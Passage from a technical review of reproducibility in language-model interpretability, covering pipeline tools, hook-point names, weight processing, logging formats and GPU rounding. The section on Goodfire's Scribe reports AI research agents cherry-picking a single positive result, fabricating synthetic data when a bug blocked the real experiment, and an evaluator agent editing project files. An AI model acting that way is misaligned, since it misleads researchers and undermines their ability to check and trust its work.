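A short function writes the configuration for each run, and the main loop takes about 20 lines. For MLPs and attention, the function restores a window of ten neighbouring layers around the chosen one. At the first layer, half of the window would fall outside the model, so the function restores only five. A reader could miss this in the code, but the configuration lists every restored layer. Wu and colleagues state that their heat map fully reproduces the original figure. They don't compare the underlying numbers, so the claim rests on how similar the two figures look.

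### Pipelines with named results in Murano

In Murano, the framework that Bayat Makou and colleagues used for the truth direction, an experiment is a pipeline of steps. Each step declares the named results it reads and writes, which shows how the steps depend on each other. For example, one step loads some text and stores it as `prompts`. The next reads `prompts`, computes which word the model would predict if it stopped after each layer, and stores the predictions as `logit_lens`. Steps identify components of the model using Murano's standard address format.

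These declarations let Murano check a pipeline without running it. The `validate()` function goes through the steps in order and checks that every result a step needs comes from an earlier step. It also checks types where the steps declare them. If two steps write to the same name, Murano warns that the second will overwrite the first one's result.

The checks have limits. `validate()` assumes that the pipeline starts with no stored results, so it is less useful for a pipeline that continues from earlier work. `run()` checks each step's inputs just before that step, so an error near the end may appear only after hours of computing. `run()` also does not check that a step's output has the declared type. Neither function can detect a wrong layer, because activations from layer 14 and layer 15 have the same name and type.

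A pipeline is still Python code. Each step holds its own settings, and no single file contains them all. In the truth direction experiment, a function in the notebook set the token positions for adding the vector. The declared names show the order of the steps, but a reader has to open that function to find the positions.

### Two reproductions with Murano

Bayat Makou and colleagues tested Murano on two published studies. The first was *Interpretability in the Wild*, a 2023 study of how GPT-2 small predicts "Mary" as the person John gives a drink to. The study found three "name mover" heads that attend to the correct name and copy it, and two "negative" heads that work against them. It also found "S-inhibition" heads, which reduce the name movers' attention to John, the name that appears twice.

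To check the name movers, Bayat Makou and colleagues replaced the output of one attention head at a time with its output on an altered prompt, then measured the change in the model's preference for the correct name. The preference fell most when they replaced the three published name movers and rose most when they replaced the two published negative heads. When they converted the name movers' outputs into words, the right names were among the top five in 96 to 100% of cases, compared with 100% in the original study.

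The S-inhibition result only partly held. A head uses a query to select where to attend and values to carry information from there. The original study reported that the S-inhibition heads affect the name movers' queries but not their values. In the reproduction, changing the queries weakened the preference for the correct name through two of the three name movers, by 28.9% and 22.8% of the gap between the normal and altered prompts. Through the third, it strengthened the preference by 4.9%. Changing the values had no measurable effect, as in the original.

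In a further test, the researchers replaced the outputs of all three name movers with their averages, and the preference for the correct name rose about 1%, from 3.484 to 3.520. So this test does not show that the model needs these heads. The reason may be the backup heads described in the original study, which take over when the name movers stop working, but Bayat Makou and colleagues did not test that explanation.

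The second reproduction, of the truth direction in LLaMA-2-13B, found steering effects of 0.88 and 0.98, close to the original 0.85 and 0.97. Classifier accuracies differed from the original results by up to 10.53 percentage points across two kinds of classifier, two sets of training data and six test datasets.

These results show that Murano can carry out both experiments and recover most of the findings. They don't show that it makes research more reproducible, and its developers write that the case studies "do not directly evaluate readability, reproducibility, or extension effort". By their count, the search over attention heads takes 17 statements in Murano and 35 in nnsight, a more general library. But shorter code can be just as hard to rerun, and the developers ran both versions themselves. In a proper test, outside researchers would run the same experiments with and without Murano,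 and the comparison would be how many got the published numbers each way.

### When the format has no field for a method

Some researchers may object that any fixed list of fields reflects the methods that existed when someone wrote it. To use a new method, they have to wait for the developers to add it or work around the tool. The recent history of JumpReLU gives some support to this objection. *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good* reports that Anthropic described its improved training method without sample code or benchmarks, and that most researchers ignored it. SAELens added support later. The lack of code probably mattered as much as the lack of fields, but few people try a method that their usual library doesn't offer.

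Fixed fields can also hide choices. When SAELens removed the option for normalizing the decoder, its developers explained that the remaining behaviour is "always the right thing to do". They may be correct, but new users no longer see that there was a choice. Libraries also differ in which fields they include. OpenMOSS's *Sparse Dictionary Models*, the documentation for another SAE library, lists `expansion_factor` as a required field, while SAELens removed it as redundant. Converting this field is easy, since 16,384 features for activations of width 1,024 is a factor of 16, but a researcher has to do it by hand and check every other field and default in the same way.

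Developers have responded by making their tools extensible. Murano users can write a new step as long as they declare what it reads and writes. SAELens version 6 was designed partly to make it easier to add new kinds of SAE, each with its own group of fields. In pyvene, users can define a new type of intervention in a few lines of code and then name it in the dictionary like any built-in type.

Custom interventions largely solve the problem of waiting, but they can hide more of an experiment's choices. The pyvene paper's example of a custom intervention multiplies an activation by 0.3. The 0.3 is inside the new code, so the configuration dictionary contains only the intervention's name, `MultInt`. If the researcher later changes the number to 0.5, the saved configuration will stay the same. Researchers can avoid this by making the number a named field and recording the revision of the code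 that defines the new type.

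## How do researchers name the same place in different models?

A configuration identifies a hook point by name, and the name depends on the software that runs the model. For example, SAELens's tutorial configuration uses `blocks.0.hook_mlp_out`, a name from TransformerLens, which is a widely used library for recording and changing activations. A program built on another library cannot use this name without translating it.

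### One location and its names

Gemma 2 2B is an open Google model with 26 layers and a residual stream 2,304 numbers wide. SAELens' *Usage Guide* includes code for reading its residual stream after layer 12 with three libraries. Besides TransformerLens, these are Transformers, which is Hugging Face's collection of model implementations, and nnsight, which wraps those implementations so that researchers can read and change values during a run. The same location has at least six names:

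| Software | Residual stream after layer 12 |
|---|---|
| TransformerLens, older names | `blocks.12.hook_resid_post` |
| TransformerLens 3, new names | `blocks.12.hook_out` |
| Transformers, loaded with `AutoModel` | output of `model.layers[12]` |
| Transformers, loaded with `AutoModelForCausalLM` | output of `model.model.layers[12]` |
| Transformers, list of hidden states | `hidden_states[13]` |
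| nnsight | `model.model.layers[12].output[0]` |

Layer numbers start at zero in all of these, so layer 12 is the thirteenth layer. The second Transformers path has an extra `model` because `AutoModelForCausalLM` adds the part that predicts the next token and puts everything else one level deeper.

Researchers often get the 13 in the table wrong. Transformers can return the residual stream at every depth as a list, `hidden_states`, whose first entry is the embedding, the vector for each token before any layer has run. Entry 1 is therefore the output of layer 0, and entry 13 is the output of layer 12. A researcher who writes `hidden_states[12]` gets the output of layer 11. The code raises no error, because the vector has the right width and an SAE for layer 12 can process it. Neighbouring layers usually hold similar vectors, so the features may look plausible. In Gemma and Llama models, the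 last entry also differs from the last layer's direct output, because Transformers applies the final normalization before storing it.

This kind of offset could also explain the mismatch in the truth direction experiments. `hidden_states[15]` and the output of `layers[14]` are the same vector, so Marks and Tegmark's layer 15 and Bayat Makou and colleagues' layer 14 may be the same place.

The `[0]` at the end of the nnsight name can also fail. In some models, a layer returns a tuple of several objects, and `[0]` selects the activations from it. Dumas (2025) reports in *nnterp* that Llama and Qwen layers have returned the activations directly since version 4.54 of Transformers. Without the tuple, `[0]` selects the first prompt in the batch. A researcher who meant to steer 32 prompts would steer only one, and the average effect would look very weak. According to Dumas, the change caused silent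 bugs in many interpretability experiments. SAELens's Transformers example checks for a tuple before using `[0]`, but its nnsight example does not. A correct name can stop working when Transformers changes, which is another reason to record its version.

### How loading a model can change its activations

Two researchers can also read `blocks.12.hook_resid_post` in the same model and get different numbers. The older TransformerLens loading function, `HookedTransformer.from_pretrained`, rewrites the model's weights by default. This preserves the model's predictions, apart from rounding, and simplifies some analyses, but it changes activations inside the model.

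TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* describes each change. One of them, folding, concerns the normalization that comes before each attention and MLP block. In GPT-2, a LayerNorm subtracts the mean of a vector's numbers and divides by their standard deviation, which gives a vector z. It then multiplies each number by a learned weight from w and adds a learned offset b. The next operation multiplies the result by a matrix W and adds another offset c. These steps can be rearranged:

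W(w ⊙ z + b) + c = (W diag(w)) z + (W b + c)

Here ⊙ multiplies two vectors number by number, and diag(w) is a matrix with w on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. TransformerLens stores the two bracketed terms on the right in place of W and c, so the LayerNorm only has to output z instead of w ⊙ z + b. The residual stream stays the same, but an SAE trained on w ⊙ z + b would receive the wrong input.

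Centring does change the residual stream, because TransformerLens adjusts the weights that write to it so that every contribution has a mean of zero. A toy residual stream vector of (3, 5, 10), with a mean of 6, would become (−3, −1, 4). Each LayerNorm subtracts the mean anyway, so the later layers compute the same results. TransformerLens also centres the matrix that produces the logits, which shifts all the logits at a position by the same amount and leaves the probabilities unchanged.

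SAELens warns its users to load models with `from_pretrained_no_processing`, because researchers train most SAEs on raw activations and the default processing "may break your SAE". The encoder formula shows how centring can do this. The raw feature scores are W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc. If x loses its mean m, the score of feature i changes by

−m × (sum of row i of W_enc)

Some features then score too low and stay off, while others switch on when they should not. The mean differs from token to token, so adjusting b_enc by a fixed amount cannot correct the scores. The program still runs and returns a list of features.

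The damage depends on the model and the hook point. Gemma and Llama models use RMSNorm, a normalization that does not subtract the mean, so centring would change their predictions. Folding alone would not harm an SAE on Gemma 2's residual stream. Centring affects steering less than it affects an SAE. If a researcher adds a vector to GPT-2's residual stream, the later LayerNorms remove the vector's mean, so the raw and centred versions have the same effect. Their effects differ only if the researcher first scales both to a standard length, because the centred vector is usually shorter and scaling stretches it more.

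Loading without processing is the safer choice for SAEs, but some methods need the processed weights. One is direct logit attribution, which estimates how much each component contributes to a token's logit. TransformerLens recommends processing for this method because raw weights give "different (wrong) attributions". No single setting suits every experiment, so a configuration has to record which one the researcher used.

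The default has also changed. *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026) introduced a new loader, TransformerBridge, in April 2026. Earlier versions reimplemented every model, so new models were slow to add and any difference from the Hugging Face version could become a bug. TransformerBridge keeps the Hugging Face implementation and attaches hook points to it. It also keeps the raw weights unless the researcher calls `enable_compatibility_mode()`. Someone who changes only the model-loading line in an old script will therefore get different activations under the same hook names. Calling `enable_compatibility_mode()` rewrites the weights in place, and undoing it means reloading the model. In a notebook, activations recorded before and after the call may not be comparable.

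The names are changing along with the loader. The older names still work as aliases, but Larson lists their removal as a candidate for version 4.0. The TransformerLens documentation is inconsistent about when the aliases work. According to the migration guide, they are available on any bridge, but according to the compatibility page, they register only after the call to `enable_compatibility_mode()`.

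More seriously, TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure* lists both `hook_resid_mid` and `hook_attn_out` as older names for `attn.hook_out`, although the two used to be different vectors. `hook_resid_mid` was the residual stream after the attention block had added its output, and `hook_attn_out` was that output alone. Either the list contains an error or one of the older names now returns a different vector. A researcher can check by subtracting the residual stream before the layer from `hook_resid_mid`. In GPT-2, the result should equal `hook_attn_out`.

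### nnterp's standard modules

Several developers have tried to give models a common set of names. Dumas's nnterp, built on nnsight, renames the parts of each Hugging Face model to resemble Llama's layout. GPT-2's list of layers, `transformer.h`, becomes `layers`, and its `attn` becomes `self_attn`. The residual stream after layer 12 is `model.layers_output[12]` in every supported model, whether or not the layer returns a tuple. nnterp leaves Hugging Face's underlying computation unchanged.

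When a researcher loads a model, nnterp tests whether

- the outputs have the expected shapes
- the attention probabilities add up to 1, if the researcher has enabled access to them
- interventions change the model's output
- skipping layers preserves the order of cause and effect.

Dumas reports that these tests caught the change in Transformers 4.54 on the first day. That is a good reason to run them at every load, since the researcher's own code had not changed. But he describes them as sanity checks, and they cannot establish that a name refers to the right place, because the residual stream has the same shape after every layer and interventions at layers 11 and 12 both change the output.

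The paper lists 26 model classes that work with nnterp. For other models, researchers can supply their own table of names, which then belongs with the experiment's configuration. nnterp's names cover only fairly large components. The project page for version 1.3.0 lists access to attention queries, keys and values as future work (Dumas). Attention probabilities are available for some models, but nnterp finds them through variable names inside Hugging Face's code, so a new release can break that access.

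### Murano's addresses

Murano uses nnterp to access the model and adds an address format that can specify smaller parts. In `L5.self_attn.h3.Q@p-1`, `L5` is layer 5, `self_attn` is its attention block, `h3` is head 3, `Q` is that head's query, and `p-1` is the last token position. TransformerLens hook names don't include the token position.

Even so, `p-1` does not always identify the token a researcher means. Programs often pad short prompts to make all prompts in a batch the same length. If the padding comes at the end, the last position of a short prompt is padding. For the sentences about Mary and John, Bayat Makou and colleagues located the last real token of each prompt separately.

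Murano's path patching step, which tests how information travels from one component to another, accepts the `Q` field, but the other operations that take addresses reject it. The steps for recording activations and for steering take the layer and module as separate arguments. Murano standardizes only three module names: `residual`, `mlp_out` and `attn_out`. It stores any other path as the researcher typed it, so an address can look standard but work for only one family of models. Bayat Makou and colleagues did not test whether the addresses themselves help researchers.

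### interp-engine's 34 hook points

The newest attempt is interp-engine, which Neuronpedia's developer released on August 31, 2026. Neuronpedia is a website for exploring SAE features and steering models, and Lin (2026), in *Introducing*, describes interp-engine as the software behind all of the site's production work. The engine offers 34 standardized hook points for models from GPT-2 to Gemma 4. A visual guide shows where each point lies in a model and how the engine derives it, and users can compare two architectures side by side. This makes mistaken matches easier to notice than they would be in a list of names.

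Lin reports that Neuronpedia validated more than 50 models by comparing interp-engine with other interpretability engines and with Transformers, and that it found several incorrect outputs in other engines and helped fix them. If so, the errors may have affected published results that relied on those engines. But this is the developer's own account, and Lin does not identify the engines, describe the errors or say how closely outputs had to agree to count as a match. Outsiders can repeat the comparisons using the validation scripts, which Neuronpedia has published in the `interp-engine/validator` folder of its repository.

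Tolerances matter because two correct engines can differ slightly through rounding alone. The choice of what to compare also matters, and Lin writes of comparing "outputs", which could mean the model's predictions or the activations at each hook point. Matching predictions would be weak evidence that the hook points match, because reading a vector from the wrong layer does not change the model's predictions.

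### Where common names stop helping

Some newer architectures carry several residual streams for each token and mix them as the token passes through the layers, so "the residual stream after layer 12" refers to several vectors. A researcher has to specify one of them or a way to combine them, and a method written for a single stream doesn't determine which option is equivalent. interp-engine includes separate hook points for these models, which give access to the vectors but leave that choice to the researcher.

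Mixture-of-experts models replace the MLP in some or all layers with a set of smaller networks, the experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. The name `mlp_out` still identifies the combined output, but the experts that produce it vary from token to token. Murano's address has no field for the expert, and nnterp does not yet provide access to the router's scores. Small numerical errors can also change which experts receive a token. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* therefore recommends raw weights or higher precision for these models.

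A misleading name is more dangerous than a missing one because researchers may not notice the error. DeepSeek V2, V3 and R1 store keys and values in a compressed form, and TransformerLens does not offer its usual separate names for the inputs to queries, keys and values in these models. Code that needs those names will fail. In OLMo 2, the code may run but return a different vector. TransformerLens's names for the inputs to attention normally refer to the residual stream just before normalization, but OLMo 2 normalizes after each component, and the same names return the residual stream after attention. Gemma 2 normalizes both before and after its MLP, so "MLP output" could mean the vector before or after the second normalization.

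Layer numbers may not match across models even when the computation does. Layer 12 is near the middle of Gemma 2 2B, but GPT-2 small's layers run only from 0 to 11. Giving depth as a fraction of the model avoids this problem, but layers at the same relative depth may not do the same job. The heads that Trott studied varied in position across Pythia models, so the same layer and head number could identify one of these heads in one model and an unrelated head in another.

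## What should an experiment log?

A log records what happened in an experiment, which can differ from what the researcher specified in the configuration even when the program runs without errors. For example, in Inspect, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) for testing language models, a researcher can set a temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next token, for a model called Kimi K3. But K3 uses fixed sampling, so Inspect leaves the temperature out of its requests, according to AISI's *Model Providers*, even though the configuration still contains it. A provider can also change which model a name refers to. Since September 10, 2026, DeepSeek has answered requests for `deepseek-v4-flash` with a newer model, V4.1 Flash, so the same configuration tests a different model in October than it did in August.

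Researchers who run downloaded weights on their own machines avoid these two problems, but a script can still load a different model when the first one fails, or steering code can find no token to change.

### A minimal record

A log for an interpretability run should contain at least a run identifier, the code commit, the resolved configuration, the model and dataset revisions, the library versions, the hardware, the seed, the result for each example, and hashes of the files the run wrote. The record below describes an invented run that steers Gemma 2 2B while it judges three false statements. In the record, `before` and `after` are the values of P(TRUE) − P(FALSE) without and with steering.

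```
run_id: steer-0173
status: success
code: {commit: 4be19c2, uncommitted_changes: false}
config:
  model: {name: gemma-2-2b, revision: 7a1f03e}
  dataset: {name: spanish-english, revision: d03f6be}
  hook_point: blocks.12.hook_resid_post
  weight_processing: none
  position: final full stop
  vector: {file: truth_vector.npy, sha256: 9c41e7..., length: 1.0}
  strength: 6.0
  precision: float32
  seed: 42
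libraries: {torch: 2.8.0, transformer-lens: 2.16.1}
hardware: one NVIDIA A100, 80 GB
examples:
  - {id: es-017, before: -0.80, after: 0.50, change_at_hook: 6.0}
  - {id: es-018, before: -0.60, after: 0.80, change_at_hook: 6.0}
  - {id: es-019, before: -0.70, after: -0.70, change_at_hook: 0.0}
mean_shift: 0.90
files_written: {replies.jsonl: {sha256: 51d0b8...}}
```

The `uncommitted_changes` field is there because a commit identifies the code only if nobody has edited it since. A hash such as SHA-256 is a fixed-length string computed from a file's contents. Changing a single byte changes the hash, so a reader who downloads the vector can compare its hash with the logged one to check that it is the vector the run used.

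Few logs include anything like `change_at_hook`, which is the length of the difference between the activation before and after the intervention. Adding a vector of length 1 with a strength of 6 should change the activation by 6. For the third statement, the change is zero because the statement has no final full stop, so the code found no position to steer. The configuration is correct and the run finished successfully, but the average shift of 0.90 includes this example, which the intervention never reached. The average for the other two is 1.35.

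### Why keep the result for every example?

An average does not show which examples went into it. In the acronym study, a list of example IDs would have revealed immediately that the correlation came from only 20 examples.

Individual results also let readers calculate things that the original researchers did not. From the record above, a reader could count how many answers changed from FALSE to TRUE, or replace the mean with a median. With more examples, the reader could calculate error bars, whose absence was the most common failure in the consistency checks that Bai and colleagues ran. Individual results also make it easier to compare runs. If two runs each get 80 of 100 statements right, a reader can check whether they failed on the same 20 statements or on 40 different ones, which would make the matching scores a coincidence.

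The example IDs in a log are reliable only if each ID stays with the same example. When Inspect resumes an interrupted run, it reuses finished results by matching IDs. AISI's *Log Files* warns that automatically assigned numbers do not work for this matching if the researcher shuffles the dataset. Inspect refuses to reuse the results if it detects that its own shuffle function was used. It does not detect other ways of shuffling, so the resumed run could test some examples twice and others never.

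### Training metrics and private dashboards

In SAE training, the log mostly consists of measurements over time. Researchers often send these to an experiment tracker, a service that stores measurements from many runs and draws charts of them. SAELens recommends the tracker Weights and Biases for any real training run. The metrics it sends include

- sparsity, which researchers usually measure as the average number of active features per token
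- the mean squared error between each activation x and its reconstruction x̂
- dead features, which never or almost never activate
- explained variance.

The last of these is usually

1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²)

where x̄ is the mean activation. It equals 1 if the reconstruction is perfect and 0 if the SAE does no better than always returning the mean. Unlike the squared error, explained variance does not depend on the scale of the activations, so it is better for comparing SAEs trained with different normalization. Neither number means much without the sparsity, because an SAE can reconstruct activations well by using a great many features.

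The tutorial run logs its metrics every 30 steps, for 1,000 measurements over 30,000 steps, and runs a further evaluation every 600 steps. If the charts showed that many features died around step 10,000, nobody could load the SAE from step 9,000 to investigate, because the tutorial sets the number of checkpoints, or snapshots of the SAE during training, to zero.

If a researcher turns on both checkpoints and Weights and Biases, SAELens also uploads the checkpoints to Weights and Biases. Projects there can be private, and readers without access may be left with `cfg.json` on Hugging Face, which contains the settings but no record of how training went. Researchers can solve this by exporting the measurements and publishing them next to the weights. A table with 1,000 rows and a dozen metrics takes up well under a megabyte.

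### Saved activations

Activations take up far more space. At two bytes per number, the 2,304-number activations of one Gemma 2 2B layer for a million tokens need

1,000,000 × 2,304 × 2 bytes ≈ 4.6 GB

Storing activations from all 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B for a million tokens takes about 120 GB, and a million tokens is very little for training an SAE. The SAELens tutorial uses 122.88 million tokens. At 1,024 four-byte numbers per token, storing those activations would take about 503 GB, for a model with only 21 million parameters. The documentation of saev, a library for training SAEs on image models, estimates 723 GB for one layer of a model that has processed 1.2 million images. *Interpretability Infra at Frontier Scale*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes collecting 3 billion activations from the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 Thinking in one night. Even at Gemma 2 2B's smaller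 width, these would take up 13.8 TB.

Most researchers can't publish files of this size, so others need to be able to recompute the activations. saev writes a `metadata.json` file that lists the model, layers, dataset, number of images and seed, among other settings. It also chooses the folder based on the settings, which helps keep activations from different layers separate. With a file like this, the 2024 version of SAELens could have rejected stored activations from the wrong layer. But saev's file doesn't record library versions, so if a software update changes the activations, the metadata will stay the same.

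Researchers also need to know which token each activation vector belongs to. According to DMI's *Beyond Hidden States*, vLLM, a fast program for running language models, can now save activations with their token IDs. If a sentence ends with the word "China", a reader can use the IDs to tell whether a vector came from that word or from the full stop after it.

The log should record the precision of the run separately from the number format of the saved file, because the two can differ. The Kempner Institute's *Extract activations for interpretability* tells users whose model ran in bfloat16 to convert the activations to 32 bits before saving them in a NumPy file. The conversion doubles their size without adding precision, and the file then looks as though the model ran in 32 bits.

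A small sample of activations is easy to share even when the full set is not. Activations from one layer of Gemma 2 2B take up 4.6 MB for 1,000 tokens, and anyone repeating the experiment could first compare their own activations with these. A sample like this from Marks and Tegmark would have let Bayat Makou and colleagues check whether the two teams' layers 15 and 14 were the same point in the model.

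### Scribe's notebooks

When an AI agent runs an experiment, there may be no researcher who remembers what happened. Goodfire's Scribe tool has agents work in Jupyter notebooks, which combine code with its output. According to Goodfire's *You and Your Research Agent*, each notebook has a timestamp and a descriptive name, and the agent receives text, images and error messages as the code runs. Agents that worked with scripts tended to leave near-duplicate files with names like `run_analysis_fixed_parallel.py`. Bai and colleagues used Scribe both for the agents that did the research and for the one that evaluated it.

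A notebook saves what the code printed, which may be much less than it computed. By default, PyTorch prints only the first three and last three numbers of a 2,304-number vector. Notebooks also lack fixed fields, so comparing 50 runs means reading 50 notebooks unless the agent writes a structured log as well.

Even with a good record, an agent can describe its results misleadingly. Goodfire has seen agents emphasize the one input in 100 that gave a positive result, and generate synthetic data when a bug blocked the real experiment. A reader can find both problems in the code, but checking takes time, and Goodfire calls human verification the main bottleneck. Other models can do some of the checking. In one case, GPT-5 found an error in Claude Sonnet 4's experiment by reading the session transcript.

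The agent should not be able to rewrite the experiment log. Bai and colleagues restricted their evaluator's access after it edited project files in early runs, and they used version control to detect further changes.

### Inspect's log format

AISI released Inspect as open-source software in May 2024. Its logs are a useful model because they have a detailed, documented structure for individual examples, which Inspect calls samples. AISI's *inspect_ai.log* lists the fields, and most of the minimal record has a place among them:

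| Minimal record | Inspect's fields |
|---|---|
| Run identifier | `run_id` |
| Code | `revision`, with the commit and a `dirty` flag for uncommitted changes |
| Resolved configuration | `task_args`, which includes defaults; `task_args_passed` holds only what the user typed |
| Model | Name and arguments, but no separate field for the revision |
| Dataset | Name, location, sample IDs and whether Inspect shuffled it, but no revision |
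| Library versions | `packages` |
| Seed | Part of the settings for generating text |
| Hardware and file hashes | No fields of their own; the researcher can add them under `metadata` |
| Results for each example | Input, target, output, scores, errors and a list of events |

Inspect also records configuration changes made during a run. If someone raises a time limit halfway through, the log keeps the original configuration and adds the change, along with who made it and when. A function combines the two into the final configuration. Earlier samples ran under the old limit, so each sample stores the limit that applied to it.

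Researchers can correct individual scores afterwards, and Inspect can recompute the overall metrics from them. To recompute a custom metric, Inspect also needs the code that defines it. AISI advises users to let Inspect run that code only for logs they trust.

These logs can reach several gigabytes. Inspect's default format takes about an eighth of the space of plain text, and a program can read a log's general information without loading the samples. Other tools can also use the format. For example, Docent, Transluce's program for analysing transcripts, imports Inspect logs with their sample IDs, targets and scores.

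To cover interpretability, the format would need fields for interventions and activations. An intervention entry needs a hook point, token positions, a strength, the hash of the vector, and a measurement showing that the intervention took effect. An activation entry needs a hook point, positions, and a reference to a separate file containing the values, which would soon take up more space than the rest of the log.

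AISI has built part of this. *vLLM plugin for interacting with activations during inference* describes vLLM-Lens, an extension by Alan Cooney that lets Inspect read activations and steer models running in vLLM. It returns activations in the model output's metadata. A steering vector has named fields for its values, layers, token positions, scale and an option called `norm_match`, but none for a hash or the vector's origin. The extension covers only the residual stream. AISI also lists TransformerLens and nnterp as model providers, but running a model through them does not by itself log its activations.

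*vLLM-Lens* (2026), a tool announcement, includes an example that scores a model's honesty. A classifier reads the activations at layer 21 for every token, and the code returns the average as the sample's score. It would be better to log the individual token scores too, because they show which tokens raised the average. Recording activations slows generation. In the developers' own test with a 30-billion-parameter model, saving one layer for every token slowed it by about 20%.

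### How values go missing

Logging software often leaves out data to save space. By default, Inspect stores the raw request and response for only the first few calls to each model and for any calls that fail. A researcher who needs the raw requests to tell which steering vector each example received would have to turn on full logging before the run. Inspect's sample summaries also shorten long text and leave out any metadata that is not a single value, so a vector stored in the metadata would appear only in the full log (as AISI explains).

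Other values are missing from the log because the code that should record them never runs. PyTorch code usually reads and changes activations through hooks, which are functions attached to a layer. saev's documentation notes that hooks run when code calls the layer normally, but PyTorch silently skips them when code calls the layer's `forward` method directly. The layer still gives the right output, but its activations aren't recorded. If the hook was meant to steer the model, the steered and unsteered results will be identical, and a researcher could mistake this for evidence that the steering direction has no effect. A field like `change_at_hook` would reveal the error.

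Calculations can also return NaN ("not a number"), for example when a very large steering strength pushes activations beyond the range of a 16-bit format. The JSON standard, which many logs use, has no way to write NaN, so programs may replace it, drop it or produce an invalid file. AISI fixed a bug in how Inspect's log viewer handled NaN and infinite values in metadata.

A steering experiment should log how many examples it scored and how many it did not, as Inspect does for each scorer, because an average can hide missing results. Suppose that strong steering produces NaN for 30 of 100 examples, and the analysis uses a function that skips NaNs. The result is an average over the other 70, which are probably the examples that steering disrupted least.

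## Why does a second run give different numbers or features?

Two runs with the same resolved configuration and complete logs can still give different results. Small differences in activations usually come from rounding, because hardware does not always add numbers in the same order. Differences are much larger when researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) twice with different seeds, and the second SAE may contain mostly different features.

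### The order of addition

Computers store numbers with limited precision and round after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, add 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0 in bfloat16, where the next number above 1.0 is about 1.0078. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and adding 1.0 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1.0 first gives 1.0016, which rounds down to 1.0. Adding 0.0027 then gives 1.0027, which also rounds down to 1.0. With 32 bits, both orders give the same result.

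Each number in an activation is typically a sum of hundreds or thousands of products. A GPU splits the sum into parts, computes them in parallel and combines the partial totals. The split depends on the kernel, the routine that performs an operation such as matrix multiplication. Software chooses kernels to suit the GPU and the shape of the matrices, as Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*. Adding prompts to a batch changes the shape of the matrices, so it can change the rounding.

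GPU generations also differ in the arithmetic of their tensor cores, the units that multiply matrices quickly, and NVIDIA does not officially document the differences. Tensor cores often shorten the inputs of a 32-bit multiplication to a format called TF32 unless the researcher turns this off, so `dtype: float32` does not guarantee 32-bit arithmetic. The `autocast` options in SAELens have the same effect.

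The same prompt in the same batch on the same GPU will usually give identical activations. On a shared server, however, the batch also depends on other users' requests, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out. Setting a seed does not remove the resulting differences in rounding, because the seed controls random sampling.

### When a rounding error matters

Rounding differences rarely affect an average over many examples, but they can matter at a cut-off. If a JumpReLU feature has a threshold of 0.500 and its raw score is 0.501 on one GPU and 0.499 on another, its activation is 0.501 on the first and zero on the second. In a TopK SAE with k = 64, a tiny difference can swap the features ranked 64th and 65th, so that a different one is kept. Rounding changes a ReLU activation only slightly, because a score that slips below zero was already close to zero.

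In greedy decoding, the model picks the most probable token at every step, so a small numerical difference can change which token it picks. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. After that token, the model was reading different text in the two runs, so activations at later positions were no longer comparable. Researchers can avoid this by saving the text from one run and feeding it to the model in both runs.

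To measure the effect, Yuan and colleagues ran four models with greedy decoding on 12 set-ups, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. One model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, writes out long reasoning before it answers. In bfloat16, its accuracy on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the set-ups. The length of its answer to the same problem had an average standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which writes shorter answers, the standard deviations were 1.92 points and 119 tokens. In 32-bit precision, neither model's accuracy on AIME'24 varied, although small differences remained on other tests.

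On 30 problems, a difference of 9.15 points amounts to fewer than three answers. But a researcher who tests a steering vector on so few problems, and uses different batch sizes for the steered and unsteered runs, could easily mistake this variation for an effect of steering.

Some apparent hardware differences come from the prompt. Llama 3.2's chat template inserts the current date into the system instruction. When Cooper and colleagues ran tests that spanned two calendar days, up to 37.6% of prompts gave different outputs on different GPUs for this reason alone. They then held the date constant. Logging the exact input token IDs would reveal this problem.

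### What identical numbers cost

Engineers can remove much of this variation, but doing so slows the model. Thinking Machines Lab developed batch-invariant kernels, which keep the result for one prompt independent of the other prompts in its batch. According to Cooper and colleagues, these kernels slow matrix multiplication by about 20%, and their results can still differ between types of GPU.

Yuan and colleagues' method, LayerCast, stores most weights in 16 bits but computes in 32, which makes rounding errors so small that they rarely change a token. However, the GPU must read a 32-bit copy of the weights for every token it generates, and reading weights is the slowest part of generation.

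ReproFuse, a system by Cooper and colleagues, fixes the order of every addition in the model's linear layers and uses only operations that give the same bits on every GPU. It gave identical results on three types of GPU in all seven matrix multiplications they tested. With LayerCast, none of the seven matched on all three, though the largest difference was only about five millionths of the output's scale. ReproFuse ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast, but LayerCast is also slow, so this doesn't show how ReproFuse's speed compares with that of an ordinary 16-bit run. ReproFuse leaves attention and normalization unchanged, so their results could still differ between GPUs.

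A difference of means over thousands of statements does not need to match bit for bit, and checking it against a tolerance fixed in advance takes much less work. It is harder to judge whether SAE training needs an exact match, because each step starts from the rounded weights of the previous one and small differences could grow. Neither team measured whether they do. A rerun with the same seed on a different GPU may therefore produce a slightly different SAE.

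### How to match the features of two SAEs

Changing the seed has a much larger effect. Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order, so that only the random starting weights differed. They then had to match the features across SAEs, because the order of features in an SAE is arbitrary.

The usual measure of similarity between two decoder directions u and v is the cosine of the angle between them:

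cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Suppose SAE A and SAE B have three features each, with these similarities:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| A3 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.65 |

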